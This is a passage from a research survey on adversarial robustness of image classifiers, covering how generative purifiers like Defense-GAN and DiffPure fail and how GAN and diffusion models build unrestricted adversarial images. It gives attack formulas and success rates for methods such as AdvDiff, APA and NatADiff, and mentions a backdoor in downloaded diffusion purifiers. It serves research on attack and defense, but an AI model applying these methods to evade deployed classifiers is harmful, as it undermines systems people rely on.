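Jang and colleagues study a case in which unnatural outputs are hard to avoid. Their simplest data lie on two interleaved half-circles in the plane ("two moons"), with one class on each. Suppose a generator G draws its codes from a single Gaussian. To cover both moons, G has to send some codes to one moon and some to the other. Because G is continuous, it maps a straight line between two such codes to an unbroken curve from one moon to the other, and this curve has to cross the empty gap. The learned manifold is then two moons joined by a bridge.

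If the learned manifold were just the two moons, f would never receive a point from the gap between them, so its decision boundary could run anywhere through the gap. If the learned manifold also includes a bridge between the moons, the boundary crosses the bridge, perhaps very close to the upper moon. An attacker can then move a point from the upper moon a short way onto the bridge, just past the boundary. Projection leaves the point unchanged because it is already on the learned manifold, and f gives it the wrong label.

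Noisy data have no sharp boundary, so Jang and colleagues work with densities. The λ-superlevel set of a density is the set of points where the density is at least λ. If we picture the density as a landscape and λ as the water level, this set is the land above water.

The first theorem gives conditions under which the islands match the classes. The noise must be small compared with the gap between classes. Specifically, the classes must be more than 2δ apart, where δ is a distance beyond which the noise density is always below λ. If λ is also low enough, the islands cover the whole data manifold and no island contains more than one class.

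The second theorem is about the number of separate regions where a density exceeds the threshold from the first theorem. This number differs between the generated density and the data density if the latent codes come from a mixture of n Gaussians, the data manifold has more than n separate pieces, and the generator G is continuous. The argument is that a mixture of n Gaussians has at most n such regions and a continuous function cannot split a connected region, so the generated density has too few.

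Some connected region where G's density is at least λ must join two separate regions where the data density is at least λ, so it contains a point between them where the data density is lower. Invert-and-classify searches among the outputs of G, so it can return a point that is off the data manifold.

### How thin can the bridge be?

The proof of the second theorem has a gap. It assumes that G maps the connected high-density regions of the latent distribution exactly onto those of the generated distribution, but G also changes the density. Where G expands volume by a factor of 1,000, the density falls by the same factor. If G stretches the link between two parts of a region enough, the density there can fall below the threshold for high density, splitting the region in two.

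In one dimension, a continuous generator can even match two-peaked data exactly. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, discuss the function

G(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(z)),

where F(x) is the probability that a data point is below x. It turns a single Gaussian into any density that is positive along the whole line, with as many peaks as we like. The theorem therefore cannot hold for every continuous generator.

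A weaker version does hold, and it depends on how steep G is. Let L be the smoothness constant of G, the most by which it can stretch the distance between two codes. If two pieces of the data manifold are a distance D apart, the codes for one piece lie at least D/L from the codes for the other. The codes in between produce points on neither piece. If G produces the two pieces equally often, an inequality that Salmona and colleagues prove implies that the share of outputs on neither piece is at least

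2Φ(D/2L) − 1.

This is 38% when L = D, 4% when L = 10D, and never zero for a finite L. In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) prove a similar bound and extend it to many pieces. Under their assumptions, if the generator covers a fixed share of the data as the number of pieces grows, the share of its outputs that are natural falls towards zero.

If noise puts a little data in the gap, an exact match becomes possible, but G may have to be extremely steep. For two equally common peaks of standard deviation 1, centred at −10 and 10, Salmona and colleagues' bound requires L to be at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

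A thin bridge is a bigger problem for a defense than for sampling, where random codes almost never produce it. Invert-and-classify minimises the distance to the input over all codes, however improbable, so an attacker can aim for the bridge.

### Tests in the plane

Jang and colleagues tested their ideas on three datasets (two moons, three spirals and two concentric circles). For each class they drew 1,000 training points and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their generators were Real NVP models, invertible networks whose codes have as many dimensions as the data.

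They trained two models for each dataset. The class-ignorant model had one fewer Gaussian than the number of classes and learned from all the data together. The class-aware model had one Gaussian per class and learned to map each Gaussian onto its own class. Plots of the superlevel sets at λ = 0.01 showed bridges between the classes in the class-ignorant models, while the class-aware models generally kept the classes apart.

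They then took 100 points from each class, moved each by 0.2 at right angles to the manifold, once in each direction, and ran invert-and-classify. The projection error is the distance between the point it returned and the original.

| Data | Mean projection error, class-ignorant | Mean projection error, class-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

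The attacked points were 0.2 from their originals, so leaving them unprojected would have given an error of 0.2. Class-ignorant projection was three to eight times worse than that, and class-aware projection was also worse on the spirals. This error measures distance, not wrong labels, so a point that projection moves along its own moon has an error but keeps its class.

Besides the bridge, the two versions differed in how they searched. The class-aware defense started a separate search on each class, so it was less likely to begin on the wrong moon and get stuck there. Jang and colleagues show one example of a search that got stuck this way and another of a search that crossed the gap.

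In a further test, both versions had the same number of starting points and were placed in front of deliberately overfitted classifiers. The class-aware version still gave decision boundaries closer to those of an ideal projection. This suggests that the bridge itself does some harm, but the comparison was visual, without error rates.

These are two-dimensional toy examples, and the results may not extend to images for two reasons. First, a Real NVP model can produce every point of the plane, so an exact search for the nearest output would return the attacked point itself. The measured errors must therefore depend on details of the search, which may not carry over to a GAN with a short latent code. Second, natural images may not form separate pieces. Salmona and colleagues call this an open question and suggest that the success of GANs on CelebA portraits may mean those portraits are not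 in well-separated groups.

### Missing and unnatural images in larger generators

Tanielian and colleagues measured both mismatches between the manifolds for a Wasserstein GAN, a common variant that is more stable to train. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. On MNIST, precision was 91.2% and recall was 93.7%, so roughly one generated digit in eleven fell outside the range of the real ones, and the generator missed about one real digit in sixteen. On Fashion-MNIST, precision was 86.3% and recall was 88.2%. These estimates depend on the classifier whose feature space was used to measure distances between neighbouring images.

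The unnatural images tended to come from codes where G is steep, as we would expect of a bridge between separate pieces of the data. Some of the digits from the steepest regions looked like both a 0 and a 6. Discarding the steepest 20% of outputs raised precision on MNIST to 93.3% but lowered recall to 91.8%. A defender could likewise bar the search from steep regions, but the defense would then distort more clean images. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) had described this trade-off between covering all the data and covering little of the space between its pieces.

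Training with class labels does not fully solve the problem at a larger scale. BigGAN, a large GAN for ImageNet, receives the class label as an input, yet Tanielian and colleagues still found unnatural images among its steepest outputs. They suggest that a single class can consist of separate pieces. Photographs labelled "bubble", for example, show bubbles in many settings.

The kind of generator affects which mismatch dominates. Salmona and colleagues trained three kinds of generator on the 3s and 7s of MNIST. The variational autoencoder produced images between the two digits. The GAN avoided such images but covered a narrower range of real digits. The diffusion model seemed to avoid both problems, but it produced the two digits in the wrong proportions.

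Diffusion purifiers can distort clean images. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that when test images differ slightly from the training data, purification pulls them towards the training distribution, which can reduce accuracy even without an attack. The diffusion purifiers in its comparison also preserved images less faithfully than the paper's own non-diffusion purifier.

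Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how far diffusion-purified images are from the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack at ε = 8/255 moved images an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals. Purification increased that distance to 3.64 with the usual random sampler and to 2.81 with a deterministic one.

If the clean images lay on the learned manifold, an exact projection would return an image at most twice the attack distance from the clean original, or about 2.2. Both figures exceed this, so either these purifiers do not find the nearest point or the learned manifold misses the clean images. As a group, the purified images did become more like clean ones, by a standard measure of distance between sets of images. The purifier seems to return a plausible image, but not the original. Wang and colleagues mapped how purifiers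 respond to small changes and reached a similar conclusion. They found that purification usually smoothed the perturbation into a consistent change and rarely restored the original.

### Diffusion models between modes

A mode is a peak in the density of the data, such as one of the moons. Despite Salmona and colleagues' results, diffusion models sometimes produce images between modes. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Of the 100 million samples they then drew from the model, some fell between neighbouring peaks, where the true density is practically zero.

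Salmona and colleagues' one-dimensional test also had peaks 20 standard deviations apart and used a training set of the same size. The most likely reason for the different result is that 100 million samples reveal events too rare to show up in an ordinary histogram. Aithal and colleagues found fewer of these rare samples when they used more training data or more sampling steps, or moved the peaks further apart. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 Gaussians, the model interpolated only between nearest neighbours.

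The interpolation comes from error in the learned score function, the direction of rising density that a diffusion model estimates and follows at each denoising step. Halfway between two narrow peaks, the true score switches abruptly from pointing at one to pointing at the other. A neural network learns a smoother switch, which leaves a region where the score directs samples only weakly toward either peak, and some samples end there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the learned score with the true one, the interpolation disappeared.

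The effect was easier to see in images. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on simple pictures that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of its outputs contained two of the same shape. The mixing happened in the network's internal representation, not in the pixels, so these outputs are not blurred averages of two pictures, and a classifier could easily treat one as a natural image. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced some hands with extra or missing fingers.

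The choice of sampler also matters. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) finds that a deterministic sampler lands between modes more often than the usual random one, even with very fine steps. A purifier with a deterministic sampler is easier to differentiate but may produce more unnatural images.

Removing the smoothing altogether would not help, because a model that followed the exact score of its training set would mostly reproduce training images, and its learned manifold would miss nearly every new natural image. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) shows that a smoothed score can make a model fill in the space between training points along the data's subspace. But the same smoothing also fills gaps that are not part of the data manifold.

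### High likelihood for the wrong images

Purifiers such as PixelDefend, which move images towards higher likelihood, rely on likely images being natural. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this assumption can fail. They trained Glow, an invertible generative model, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then measured the likelihood it gave to photographs of house numbers.

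The model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for the test images, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A model trained on clothing likewise assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. PixelCNNs, the kind of model behind PixelDefend, showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

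In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the difference between where the density is highest and where samples fall. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the origin, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 units away. A purifier that moved an input to the densest point would therefore move it away from the typical samples.

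Diffusion models have the same problem. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched several of these models for their highest-likelihood images and found blurry pictures and unnatural cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. According to *FlowPure* (2025), some diffusion purifiers explicitly maximise likelihood under the learned distribution. Without a limit on how far they could move an image, they would tend to remove its detail. PixelDefend limits this loss by keeping every colour value close to the original.

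### Which gaps have attackers used?

Defense-GAN is still the clearest case of attackers reaching unnatural images through a purifier. When Chen, Xie and Zhu attacked it, its search returned many shapes that belonged to no class. Their experiments do not isolate the bridges that Jang and colleagues describe, but such bridges would produce ambiguous shapes.

An attacker can also deliberately create a gap between the learned and true manifolds. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) presents an attack that tampers with a diffusion model before the defender adopts it. Purification can then turn a harmless image containing the attacker's trigger into an adversarial one, while the model treats images without the trigger normally. This is a danger for defenders who download a pre-trained purifier, but it doesn't show that models trained without tampering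 have the same kind of gap.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that gradient attacks on ordinary diffusion purifiers in effect target the diffusion model rather than the classifier, so the purified images follow a distribution that suits the attacker. The paper's low-frequency attack makes broad, smooth changes that stay close to the statistics of natural images. *TARO* (2026) tested this attack on CIFAR-10 and found that two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0.0% accuracy, while two newer ones, including its own, stayed substantially more accurate.

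These attacks show that a purifier can fail completely, but not which mismatch is responsible. The purified images may be unnatural, or they may be natural images that the classifier gets wrong. In the second case, a perfect generator would not help. The attack also uses a measure of perceived similarity instead of the usual pixel limit, so its success rate isn't directly comparable with rates measured at ε = 8/255.

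The link between mode interpolation and attacks on purifiers is only an inference. Aithal and colleagues generated images from pure noise, with no attacker, whereas a purifier starts from a partly noised photograph and so usually begins closer to one mode. An attacker might be able to choose inputs that begin between two modes. Aithal and colleagues also found that a sample's predicted final image keeps changing late in the process if the sample will end between modes. Using this signal, they could filter out 95% of the faulty shape images while keeping 95% of the good ones, and for hands the figures were 80% and 81%. A purifier could use the same check to reject inputs, although an attacker who knew about it could try to evade it.

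The evidence on misplaced likelihood is just as indirect. Nan and colleagues argue that standard purifiers suit only perturbations that an attacker adds to the image, which excludes blur. If a model gives blurry images a high likelihood, moving a blurred input towards higher likelihood may not sharpen it. That would explain a weakness to blur, but the likelihood studies did not attack a purifier.

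## Can a generative model build adversarial examples from scratch that people still label correctly?

Most attacks start from an existing image and limit how much the attacker may change it. This limit is mainly meant to preserve the label, since a small enough change should leave the image showing the same thing. But someone who wants to fool a traffic-sign classifier could also make a new stop sign with a different font and size. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to argue that any image that fools the classifier without confusing people is a possible threat. Its lead author, Yang Song, had also led the work on PixelDefend.

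### The definition

The definition uses an oracle o, which stands for human judgement. It gives a label to every image in a set O, the images that look realistic to people. For a classifier f, the unrestricted adversarial examples are

{x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x)}.

This definition does not refer to an original image or a distance. An ordinary adversarial example must meet the same condition and also lie within ε of a test image that f labels correctly, so it is also unrestricted.

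Unrestricted and on-manifold adversarial examples overlap, but neither set contains the other. A clear test photograph that f misclassifies belongs to both. A photograph with faint noise added lies off the data manifold, but it can still be an unrestricted adversarial example because people recognise it. The ambiguous SineNet curves lie on the manifold but are not unrestricted adversarial examples, because people cannot reliably label them.

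Song and colleagues imagine an ideal generator g(z, y) that can produce every image in O from a latent code z and a label y, and whose output always shows class y. An attacker could then find every unrestricted adversarial example by searching for pairs (z, y) where the classifier f gives f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. A real generator's images are only guaranteed to lie on its learned manifold, so someone still has to check whether each image shows class y and resembles natural data.

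Perfect projection onto the manifold learned by the attacker's generator would not change these images, but a defender would normally have trained a different generator, whose manifold might not contain them.

### Searching a class-conditional GAN

The attack uses an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN). Its generator receives a label along with the code, and an extra network c learns to predict the labels of real and generated images. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real and c classifies as the given label.

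The attacker chooses the class y that people should see and the wrong class y′ that f should output. Starting from a random code z⁰, the attacker then searches for the code z that minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and the three terms are:

- L₀ = −log f(y′ | g(z, y)), which is small when f is confident in the wrong class.
- L₁ = the average over the code's coordinates of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − r, 0), which is zero as long as every coordinate stays within r of its starting value.
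- L₂ = −log c(y | g(z, y)), which is small when the auxiliary classifier still recognises the intended class.

L₁ adds variety, since without it every search for a given class might end at the same image. L₂ is meant to preserve the label, but it works only if c and f make different mistakes. Song and colleagues hypothesize that they do. If any wrong label is acceptable, L₀ favors the one to which f assigns the highest probability.

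They also argue that the search should succeed even with an ideal generator. If f's score for the wrong class changes roughly linearly with the code, the attacker can change each coordinate slightly in the direction that raises the score, and with enough coordinates these small effects together change the label. This is a familiar explanation of pixel attacks, although a code usually has far fewer coordinates than an image has pixels.

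A second version of the attack adds a small trainable change to every pixel of the generated image. This generally moves the image off the learned manifold, so the basic version is more relevant to projection-based defenses.

### How people labelled the generated images

Song and colleagues had five paid online workers label each image and treated the majority vote as the correct label. Workers could also answer "N/A" if an image did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

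The main test was against two MNIST classifiers with certified defenses. A certificate proves that no change within a given limit can make the classifier mislabel a particular image. At a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the certificates guaranteed that small-perturbation attacks could succeed on at most 35.0% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. The researchers generated 1,000 images of each digit to attack each classifier, and people labeled 86.6% and 88.8% of them, respectively, as the intended digit.

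The classifiers mislabelled all of these images by design, so the two percentages are the share of images that people still labelled as intended. As Song and colleagues point out, the attack did not break the certificates. They cover small changes to given images, and the generated digits are new images.

The averages combine very different rates for individual digits. Against the first classifier, people accepted 96.8% of the generated 8s but only 48.3% of the 1s. Perhaps a 1 has so few features that even a small change can make it stop looking like a 1.

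The attack also worked on adversarially trained networks, this time targeting a specific wrong class. People correctly labeled 85.2% of the generated images for MNIST, 84.2% for photographs of house numbers and 91.1% for CelebA portraits. PGD attacks on the same networks succeeded 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time, but they could change each image only slightly, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

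People could usually read the generated digits but could often tell they were synthetic. When workers saw a generated digit next to a real one, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time for the first certified classifier and 78.2% for the second, where chance would be 50%. They spotted PGD images more often, 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, when the perturbation budget was large enough to give PGD a similar success rate. The generated digits are therefore good evidence of unrestricted adversarial examples but weaker evidence of on-manifold ones, since an image can have a clear label and still look unlike real data.

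### Is the error the classifier's or the generator's?

As in the earlier latent attacks, the generator may draw another class or an ambiguous shape, so f's answer may not be an error. The search probably makes both problems more common than among random samples, because it selects images that f assigns to another class, and the generator can produce such images by drawing that class.

The majority vote removes most of these cases, but it is slightly too strict. If the generator intended a 4, f answered 9 and people saw a 7, the study counted the image as a failure, even though f was wrong and the image meets the definition.

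Tests on other classifiers provide further evidence that the errors come from the classifier rather than the digits. Song and colleagues took the digits that had fooled one adversarially trained network, kept those whose intended labels people had confirmed, and tested other classifiers on them. Two networks of a different design and an ordinarily trained version of the attacked network labelled 93% to 95% of the digits correctly. The two certified classifiers labelled 77% and 84% correctly. If the digits had been hard to read, we would expect all the networks to have low accuracy.

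Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, report a less favourable result for the GAN attack. They asked 20 people to look for digits whose class had flipped, among 50 images from the GAN attack and 50 from their own diffusion-based method. People reported a flip in 425 of 1,000 judgements of the GAN images and in 102 of 1,000 judgements of the diffusion images.

That is about three times the failure rate in the original study. But Dai and colleagues ran the GAN attack on different networks, told people to look for flips, and counted single judgements instead of majority votes. With only 50 images per method, a few bad ones also change the rate a lot. In both studies, a sizeable minority of the images failed.

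Dai and colleagues blame the latent code. The generator learned from randomly drawn codes, not from codes that an attacker had pushed towards an error. Because the code is short, a small change to it can also alter what the whole image shows.

### How small changes can shift a label

Even a strict limit on pixel changes does not guarantee that people will still give an image the same label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that people label them differently but the classifier does not. By the definition above, such an image is an unrestricted adversarial example, and its correct label is the new one.

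*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, illustrates this with the concentric spheres. Its classifier estimates a point's length from 490 of its 500 coordinates and is nearly always right. An attacker can take any point on the inner sphere and enlarge only the ten ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. This changes the true label but leaves the classifier's output the same.

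For each of 100 MNIST test digits, Tramèr and colleagues searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the digit towards its match as far as the perturbation budget allowed. Forty people labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

| Largest change per pixel | How the researchers made the images | Label changed |
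|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | automatically | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

Another classifier was certified to at least 87% accuracy under changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it assumes the original label is still right even where people now see another digit.

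These results also matter for generated images. The version of the GAN attack that adds pixel changes allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, on the assumption that small noise preserves the label. At that limit, deliberate attempts to change the label worked on about one digit in five. The vote still caught any changed labels, but the limit alone would not have prevented them.

### Guiding a diffusion model towards errors

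AdvDiff, the method of Dai and colleagues, replaces the GAN with a diffusion model that accepts a class label and starts from pure noise. After each denoising step, the attacker nudges the partly cleaned image towards the wrong class:

x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + w · σₜ² · ∇ log f(y′ | xₜ₋₁),

where w sets the strength of the nudge and σₜ² is the variance of the randomness in that step.

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Each denoising step draws the next image from a normal distribution. To draw only images that f would classify as y′, we multiply the density of that distribution by f's probability for y′. If the logarithm of this probability is nearly linear over the short step, the product is again a normal distribution with the same variance, and its mean shifts by σₜ² times the gradient of that logarithm.

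AdvDiff also adjusts the starting noise. After generating an image, the attacker computes the gradient of f's score for y′ with respect to that image, adds a multiple of the gradient to the initial noise, and generates again. The experiments used up to ten rounds on MNIST and up to five on ImageNet.

On two adversarially trained MNIST networks, AdvDiff succeeded 88.6% and 86.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% and 75.1% for the GAN attack. On ImageNet, it fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 (a common image classifier) 99.8% of the time and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 92.4% of the time. AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255, fooled the adversarially trained network 56.2% of the time. These rates count an image as a success when f's prediction differs from the class the model was meant to generate, so they include any images that actually show a different class.

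Dai and colleagues argue that many tiny nudges to a full-sized image disturb its content less than one strong push on a short code. The lower rate of reported flips on MNIST supports this. But their formula closely follows classifier guidance, a standard way to make a diffusion model generate a chosen class. For example, the model may be given the label "mushroom" while the nudges move the image toward features that f associates with another class. The better f has learned that class, the more likely the nudges are to produce an image of it.

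This would make flipped labels a particular concern for attacks on robust classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which researchers used a slightly robust network to find modest changes that made CIFAR-10 images look convincingly like another class.

At every denoising step, *ScoreAdv* (2025) also adds a gradient from the target classifier, then blends the result with a noised reference image.

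### Editing photographs in Stable Diffusion

Other attacks start from a photograph but set no limit on the pixel changes. Several use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that removes noise from a compressed form of the image and then decodes the result into pixels. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, ACA (Adversarial Content Attack). The attacker first runs the denoising backwards to find noise from which the model can rebuild the photograph, then alters this noise, within a limit, until the rebuilt image fools a classifier.

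ACA saves memory when computing gradients by treating the whole denoising process as multiplication by a constant, much as BPDA treats a purifier as the identity.

Small changes to the noise can alter the content of the scene. *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a woman sitting in a sled with a man standing beside her, from which an existing attack removes the seated person. The paper's own attack, also called SCA, keeps more of the original by storing information about the photograph in the noise added at every step and by giving the model a detailed caption. On LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, SCA's images scored 0.14, compared with 0.60 for those from another attack, ACA.

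The closer resemblance barely lowered the success rate. In these experiments, the attacker builds the images against one network and tests them on nine others. Across four choices of the first network, SCA's average success rate on the other nine ranged from 54.5% to 59.3%, and ACA's from 54.4% to 59.5%. Pan and colleagues publish higher averages for SCA, which also include the network that the attacker had full access to.

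Jiang and colleagues raised the rates further by treating the attack as a problem of satisfying preferences, as developers do when they tune image generators to people's taste. The attacker has two preferences, that the image should resemble the photograph and that it should fool the classifier. A search that pursues both at once can gain on one by sacrificing the other. Their method, APA, therefore works in two stages:

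1. Fine-tune a small set of extra weights in the diffusion model on the photograph, so that the model keeps reproducing it even when the noise changes.
2. Change the noise to fool a classifier, using gradients from both the finished image and the intermediate steps. Averaging over these intermediate images, with random resizing and changes in brightness, helps the attack work on other networks.

The strongest version of APA fooled the nine other networks 74.8% to 88.0% of the time. These rates include errors on photographs that the networks already misclassified unaltered, about 7% for a typical network. Some of the images also fooled classifiers protected by diffusion purifiers. APA was weaker against an adversarially trained vision transformer, which it fooled 42.1% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ACA.

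Part of APA's success seems to come from changing the photographs more. A variant that alters the numerical form of the text prompt instead of the noise produced much closer copies, with an LPIPS of 0.09 compared with 0.23, but its average success rate was 62.1% compared with 88.0%.

### Human checks and automatic scores

Studies of diffusion attacks on photographs rely heavily on automatic quality scores, which can miss a changed label. For example, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, so a flawless picture of the wrong class may barely affect it.

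Other scores rate an image on its own. ACA's images scored better than the unaltered photographs on all five such scores that Pan and colleagues used. But on three of four measures of similarity to the original, ACA did worst of the ten attacks compared. An attractive image of something else would also score well on its own and poorly on similarity.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked people whether adversarial images looked real or modified. They tested six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, including ACA. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). To pass, an attack's average rating had to be within 0.2 of the average for real photographs. All six attacks failed; the best, a diffusion attack called AdvPP,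 was 1.1 points below real photographs, and ACA was 1.9 below.

AdvPP also fooled the classifier least often, on 8% of the photographs. The most successful attack, a recolouring method called NCF, fooled it on 92%, but people found its images the most obviously altered.

A combined ranking from eight automatic scores almost reversed the human ranking, with NCF first and AdvPP and ACA last. Sample size may explain part of the reversal, because the Fréchet distance, one of the eight scores, tends to be overestimated when there are few images. The scores covered only successful attacks, about 240 images for AdvPP and 2,700 for NCF. Scores for individual images avoid that problem, but even the best of the 15 that Fazlija and colleagues tested rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings.

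Participants judged whether an image looked modified, not what it showed. An oddly coloured lizard can look modified and still be recognizable as a lizard, so these ratings do not measure how many of the images kept their label. Fazlija and colleagues did guard against another source of false successes by using only photographs that show a single ImageNet object. If a photograph shows both a cup and a table, an attacker can claim success when the classifier switches from one correct answer to the other.

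Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a similarity score good enough to replace human labels is at least as hard as building a classifier that never disagrees with people. If a score always rated two images of the same class as closer than two images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by comparing it with one known example of each class and choosing the nearest.

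## Does diffusion purification escape the limit?

Unlike a perfect projection, DiffPure changes even a clean photograph slightly, so it may move an on-manifold adversarial example to a point that the classifier labels correctly. How often this happens depends on the size of the error region compared with the noise.

### What noise does to an error on the manifold

Suppose the diffusion model is perfect. Once DiffPure has turned the image x into the noisy image x(t*), the denoising steps draw a new natural image x′ at random, with probability proportional to

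p(x′) · exp(−‖x(t*) − √α · x′‖² / (2(1 − α))).

The first factor is how common x′ is among natural images. The second increases as x′ fits the noisy image better. The output is therefore a natural image from a neighbourhood of x that grows with the noise.

In the worked example in the plane, the data lie on the horizontal axis, and f mislabels the points between 0 and 0.1. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and ignore the slight shrinking by √α. Purification sets x₂ to zero, as projection does, but it also shifts x₁ by a random amount with standard deviation √2 · σ, because adding the noise and removing it each shift x₁. With σ = 0.05, purification moves the misclassified point at 0.05 beyond 0.1, where f gives the right label, 24% of the time. But it moves the correctly classified point at 0.15 below 0.1, where f gives the wrong label, equally often.

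Purification escapes small isolated errors more easily. Suppose f also mislabels a pocket of width 0.02 deep inside the positive class. Projection leaves a point at the centre of this pocket unchanged, while purification with the same noise returns it to the pocket only 11% of the time. Purification would therefore defeat most attacks that rely on the pocket.

Given the noisy image, a perfect model draws x′ from the same distribution that x came from, so the two are interchangeable. The purifier therefore moves as many natural images into the error set as out of it, and f mislabels the same share of natural images with or without purification. Purification can still stop an attacker from aiming precisely at a rare error. The attacker now needs an image whose neighbours f mostly gets wrong, or one close to a class boundary.

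### How much noise to add

More noise can move an image out of larger pockets of error, but it also makes x′ more likely to belong to another class. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 at two noise levels. With the usual t* = 0.1, DiffPure labelled 89.2% of clean images correctly, and 81.6% under a BPDA attack at ε = 8/255. With less noise, the figures were 91.4% and 77.6%. The extra noise lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by four. BPDA is weak against diffusion purifiers, so both figures under attack are probably too high.

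Dai and colleagues also propose a purifier of their own, which erases detail mainly by blurring. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, then uses a diffusion model trained for super-resolution to fill the detail back in. They tested several sizes of blur on ImageNet photographs, using AutoAttack at ε = 8/255:

| Size of blur, in pixels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
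|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5 | 75.3% | 67.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| 7 × 7 | 68.3% | 66.8% |

With the largest blur, the attack lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, so more blur could barely reduce the attack's effect. Most of the remaining errors come from lost detail, and more blur makes them worse.

### What purifiers do to small changes

The finding by Wang and colleagues that purifiers rarely restore the original image comes from a simple test. They raised or lowered each colour value of a photograph at random by 16/255, purified the result ten times and averaged the outputs. They then subtracted the average output for the unaltered photograph. After doing this with five noise patterns, they sorted the colour values into three groups:

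- Purified values never moved by more than 2/255.
- Smooth values always moved by more than that and in the same direction, even though the noise had sometimes raised them and sometimes lowered them.
- Sensitive values were all the others, whose output still depended on the noise.

Many values were smooth and fewer were purified. At smooth values, the consistent shift alters the image but gives an attacker little control over how it changes.

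Some of this consistency may come from the method. All five comparisons subtract the same baseline, which is an average of ten random runs and so still contains some error. That error would shift all five differences in the same direction.

The noise was also random, whereas an attacker can choose changes that survive purification. At ε = 4/255, attacks that Wang and colleagues computed against the classifier alone fooled a system protected by DiffPure 6.0% of the time. When they computed the attack through a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, it succeeded 63.6% of the time, although it used no gradients from DiffPure.

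### Steering an image between two classes

Pixel attacks do not test how DiffPure handles misclassified images that look natural. The most direct evidence comes from *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), which generates such images. It builds on the observation that photographs that fool classifiers often contain something associated with the wrong class. In one of its examples, a network labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough.

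Their attack, also called NatADiff, uses Stable Diffusion to generate an image of one class with some features of another. Suppose people should see a tiger and the classifier should see toilet paper. At each denoising step, the model estimates the noise in the image three times: without a prompt, with the prompt "tiger", and with the prompt "toilet paper and tiger". Subtracting the first estimate from the other two gives v₁, which steers towards tigers, and v₂, which steers towards images with both. The attack then uses the noise estimate

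ε₀ + 7.5 · [(1 − μ) · v₁ + μ · v₂],

where ε₀ is the estimate without a prompt. The weight μ sets how strongly the image moves towards the overlap of the two classes, and Collins and colleagues chose 0.2.

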